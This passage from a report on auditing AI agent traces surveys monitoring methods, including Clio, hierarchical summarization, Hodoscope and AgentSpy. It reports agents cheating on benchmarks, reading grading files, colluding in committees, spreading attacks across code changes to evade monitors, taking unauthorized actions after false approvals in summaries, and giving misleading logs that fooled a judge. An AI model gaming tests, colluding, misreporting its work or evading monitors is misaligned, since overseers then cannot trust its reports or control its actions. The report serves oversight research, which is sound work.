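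These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are well behind the ones companies now use as monitors, and a current model would probably detect a blood type in place of an address. The 60.9% is best read as a warning that a monitor can fail to use evidence it has, but the bound applies to any model.

How much a second run helps also depends on the question. Xu repeated the test for sycophancy, where an assistant's verdict follows the user's stated opinion, by running each request again with the opposite opinion. With two runs and a rule, the models averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. Two of seven models lost up to 39 points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns.

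Repeating a run is also harder for an agent that has worked for days and changed live systems than for an assistant that answers one request. To repeat the agent's run, the company has to store the starting state, the inputs and the model version, and needs a safe copy of the environment.

### Evidence spread over many traces

An auditor who can't repeat a run may still be able to compare it with other existing runs. Xu cites *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026), which gathers evidence across sets of 10 to 600 traces to find reward hacking and abuse spread over many runs. Their method uses only past runs, whereas Xu's creates a new run to answer a particular question.

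A monitor can sometimes connect traces better by keeping notes than by reading more text. Xu describes work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks that an agent spreads over a series of code changes. Monitors that read more of the raw history remained easy to evade, but adding a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious links between the changes cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped a group of monitors from 93% to 47%.

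*Hodoscope* compares traces from different groups of agents, such as different models on the same benchmark. A language model describes each action in about ten words and its apparent purpose in another ten, leaving out project-specific names. The software places similar descriptions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person reads examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

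In three tests, reviewers who followed this order would have found a confirmed case of cheating within about four actions on average. Random sampling took 6, 29 and 91 actions, respectively. One case exposed a previously unknown loophole in the benchmark, and after the maintainers fixed it, the model MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

The short descriptions helped because they left out details. Without the descriptions, the software tended to group actions by project instead of by purpose, and in one test the first case of cheating dropped from 3rd place to 31st. But the method can miss behaviour that is equally common in every group or that appears in only one run.

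Even a complete set of traces may not contain evidence of collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some agents secretly colluded to pass the worse of two options. In 57% of attempts, none of the colluding agents argued for that option in public before the vote. Their best monitor based on the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

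A classifier that read the agents' internal activations, trained on agents' decisions to join or refuse, caught 45%. The monitors could not read the agents' private messages, so a company that records every channel might do better. For collusion, what the company records matters at least as much as how the monitor summarizes it.

### How Anthropic turns records into summaries

Anthropic developed *hierarchical summarization* for the launch of Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024. According to Sumers and colleagues, it works like this:

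1. A model condenses each prompt and response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. The summary has set fields, including what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. The system collects these summaries, usually for one user. Hundreds of them fit into a single context window.
3. A model reads them together and writes a report on the user's overall behaviour. It describes possible harms and cites representative interactions.
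4. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews the report.
5. If the reviewer agrees that the report points to a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The second instruction let the system catch attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. The citations let the reviewer check the model's conclusion, and the random sample guards against misleadingly chosen examples.

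Anthropic's other system looks for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain its steps:

1. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the task and the language.
2. Software turns each description of a task into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks get similar numbers, and groups them into clusters. There may be thousands.
3. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
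4. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can explore on a map.

The map can be coloured by other attributes, such as the share of conversations that a safety classifier flagged. When a cluster looks suspicious, authorized staff can open the conversations behind it.

Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Even an accurate score for each conversation would not have revealed that the accounts were coordinating.

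Clio also helps find mistakes in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was and looked for clusters where its ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged advice on résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Both teams had people check the models' work, and Tamkin and colleagues also used artificial conversations whose topics they knew:

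| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Clio's summaries of 100 random conversations | 93% accurate |
| Clio's summaries of 100 conversations already flagged as potentially harmful | 98% accurate |
| Clio's sorting of 19,476 ordinary artificial conversations into 20 categories | 94% correct |
| Clio's sorting of 19,488 harmful artificial conversations into 18 categories | 84% correct |
| Hierarchical summaries of single interactions, accurate enough to judge harm | 96% |
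| The same summaries, complete enough | 98% |

These figures are for Claude models from 2024, and current models probably do better. But the figures mostly measure summaries of single conversations, while a reviewer first reads the reports on a user's overall behaviour. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable but give no figure for them.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), other researchers used the method to study how agents changed during training. A model cut each trace from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then summarized the traces in batches of 36, using 10,000 tokens per batch. This reduced about 90 million tokens to 500,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the 50 batch summaries and suggested how the agents' behaviour had changed.

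### What summaries lose

No published study seems to compare auditors who read summaries with auditors who read full traces, so nobody knows how often a summary leads to a different decision. Existing measurements cover only particular kinds of error.

The most obvious risk of a summary is that it omits something important. Errors in Clio's summaries usually came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. It tended to keep the more harmful ones, which is what an auditor would want if the model can recognize what is harmful. But a model could easily leave out an action like reading a project's history, which looks routine until someone explains the exploit. Omissions may also be more common in summaries of agents' traces, which are much longer than most conversations.

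Even if only a few percent of summaries are inaccurate, they can outnumber the bad traces. In the earlier example of 100,000 traces a day, a 4% error rate would mean 4,000 inaccurate summaries, compared with 100 bad traces. Many of the errors would be harmless, but the auditor couldn't tell which.

Longer summaries aren't always more useful. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which language models summarized passages of about 5,000 tokens at different lengths, and another model answered questions about each passage from the summary alone. Larger models generally made better use of extra length. Some smaller ones gained little beyond about 500 words, and sometimes a longer summary led to more wrong answers, possibly because it contained inconsistencies or invented details. The passages were ordinary texts,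 so the lengths don't carry over to agents' traces, but a company could run the same test with the questions its auditors ask.

Summaries can also contain things that never happened. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of room for their full history. On a set of new tasks, two small open models invented or misstated a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and an approval in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. These rates are probably too low, because Chu's AI readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

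False approvals in the summaries affected what the agents did next. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, the number of runs with an unauthorized action fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. The drop was smaller in a later set of runs, from 17 to 11 out of 48. An auditor who relied on the same summary might also conclude that the agent had permission. Whoever designs the monitoring should copy approvals from the company's own records and keep the history that the agent has dropped.

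Summaries most easily lose details that matter only in combination. Suppose a harmless-looking detail has a 50% chance of appearing in a summary. If an auditor needs two such details from two traces, both will appear only 25% of the time. But if 200 accounts are running the same scheme, about 100 summaries will contain the detail, enough to form a cluster. This is why Clio can find large coordinated schemes even with imperfect summaries, while Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

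### Sending a few fields and keeping the trace

A company doesn't have to choose one level of detail for every trace. Each monitor can send a score and a few structured fields, and the company can keep the full trace in case the auditor asks for more. For the agent that deleted jobs on a shared cluster, the report might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Score for each kind of misbehaviour | Careless deletion 8, sabotage 2 |
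| What the agent did, from system records | Deleted 40 jobs, 35 of them belonging to other people |
| Permission, from the company's records | Approval to delete its own jobs only |
| The agent's explanation | All 40 jobs were its own |
| Where to look | Steps 212 to 219 |
| What the monitor couldn't check | Whether the other owners had agreed |

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) review 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and list the kinds of information that agents' logs can contain, including the inputs and results of each operation, the agent's stated reasoning, its permissions, and times and costs. They warn that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence for a particular conclusion.

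Some fields in a summary add little to what the auditor already has. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) split summaries of coding agents' runs into four fields. The goal field largely repeated the original request, and the edits field closely matched the submitted code. The fields for what the agent had looked at and the path it had taken contained more information specific to the run. An auditor who can already see the request and the code should probably ask for the last two fields.

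The source of the information matters because an agent's account of its own work can mislead the reader. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a small model judged 36 generated videos that lacked an event the user had asked for, and an agent could try again whenever the judge rejected a video. When the judge saw the agent's log and commentary as well as the video, its verdicts made the problem look solved, but about three quarters of the failures remained. Sending the full trace can therefore make a weak auditor's decisions worse. Keeping the agent's explanation in a separate field lets the auditor look at the actions first.

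*AgentSpy* (2026) records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts, instead of relying on the agent's own account. It reduces each run to a diagram of commands, files and hosts, and these diagrams were enough to tell runs of different tasks apart in 92.2% of comparisons. It also found that, among runs that had passed all their tests, 7% had read the grading files and 18% had done something unrelated to the task.

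### Letting the auditor ask for more

After reading the fields, the auditor can request the cited steps, ask the monitor a new question or open the whole trace. In the example of 100,000 traces a day, the scores take up about a million tokens. Adding 200 tokens of fields for each of the top 2,000 traces brings the total to about 1.4 million. If each trace is 200,000 tokens long, reading 50 in full adds 10 million tokens, while reading all 100,000 would take 20 billion.

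A tree of summaries can help the auditor find the right part of a long trace. Gong and colleagues had a model choose the relevant branches and then fetch the original text behind them. For the amount of text it read, the model answered questions more accurately this way than with several other search methods. The summaries can leave out details because they only have to point the auditor to the right place in the original text.

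Under this arrangement, nobody asks for a trace that looks harmless, so the auditor should also read some traces at random. This only finds fairly common problems, though. If 1% of traces contain a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't recognize, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to about 5% if only 0.1% of traces contain it. For rarer problems, the auditor has to rely on comparing groups or searching the fields.

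Storing traces costs much less than monitoring them. A day's 100,000 traces, at 200,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, take up 80 gigabytes, which adds up to 29 terabytes over a year. Keeping a full year of traces would cost about $600 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, while running the $0.42 monitor on every trace would cost $42,000 a day. Images and copies of the agent's environment would take more space, but cost is rarely a reason to delete text early.

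Deleting traces also limits later searches to the period the remaining traces cover. If Anthropic had deleted its traces after 90 days, its archive search could not have found the January incident.

Delay matters most when the auditor can still stop the agent. A monitor that has to block an action should send its verdict or score at once and write the summary afterwards. A few more minutes for a summary make little difference if a company reviews sessions only after they end, as OpenAI did according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). A request for more detail adds another delay, so the monitor's first report should include the facts auditors ask for most often.

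Privacy is the strongest reason not to send everyone the full trace. When used for general research, Clio instructs its models to leave out private information, discards clusters with too few users and has a model check the remaining descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters in a test on 5,000 conversations. But they offer no formal guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

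These protections can also remove what a safety auditor needs. A rule that discards small clusters would hide a scheme run from two or three accounts. Anthropic therefore turns the rule off for safety investigations, links the results to accounts and limits access to a few staff. Sumers and colleagues give summaries the same access controls as the original conversations. Companies should treat structured fields the same way, since a file name or an account number can identify a customer as easily as a paragraph of text. They can limit exposure by letting most auditors see only the scores and fields, and recording who opens a full trace and why.
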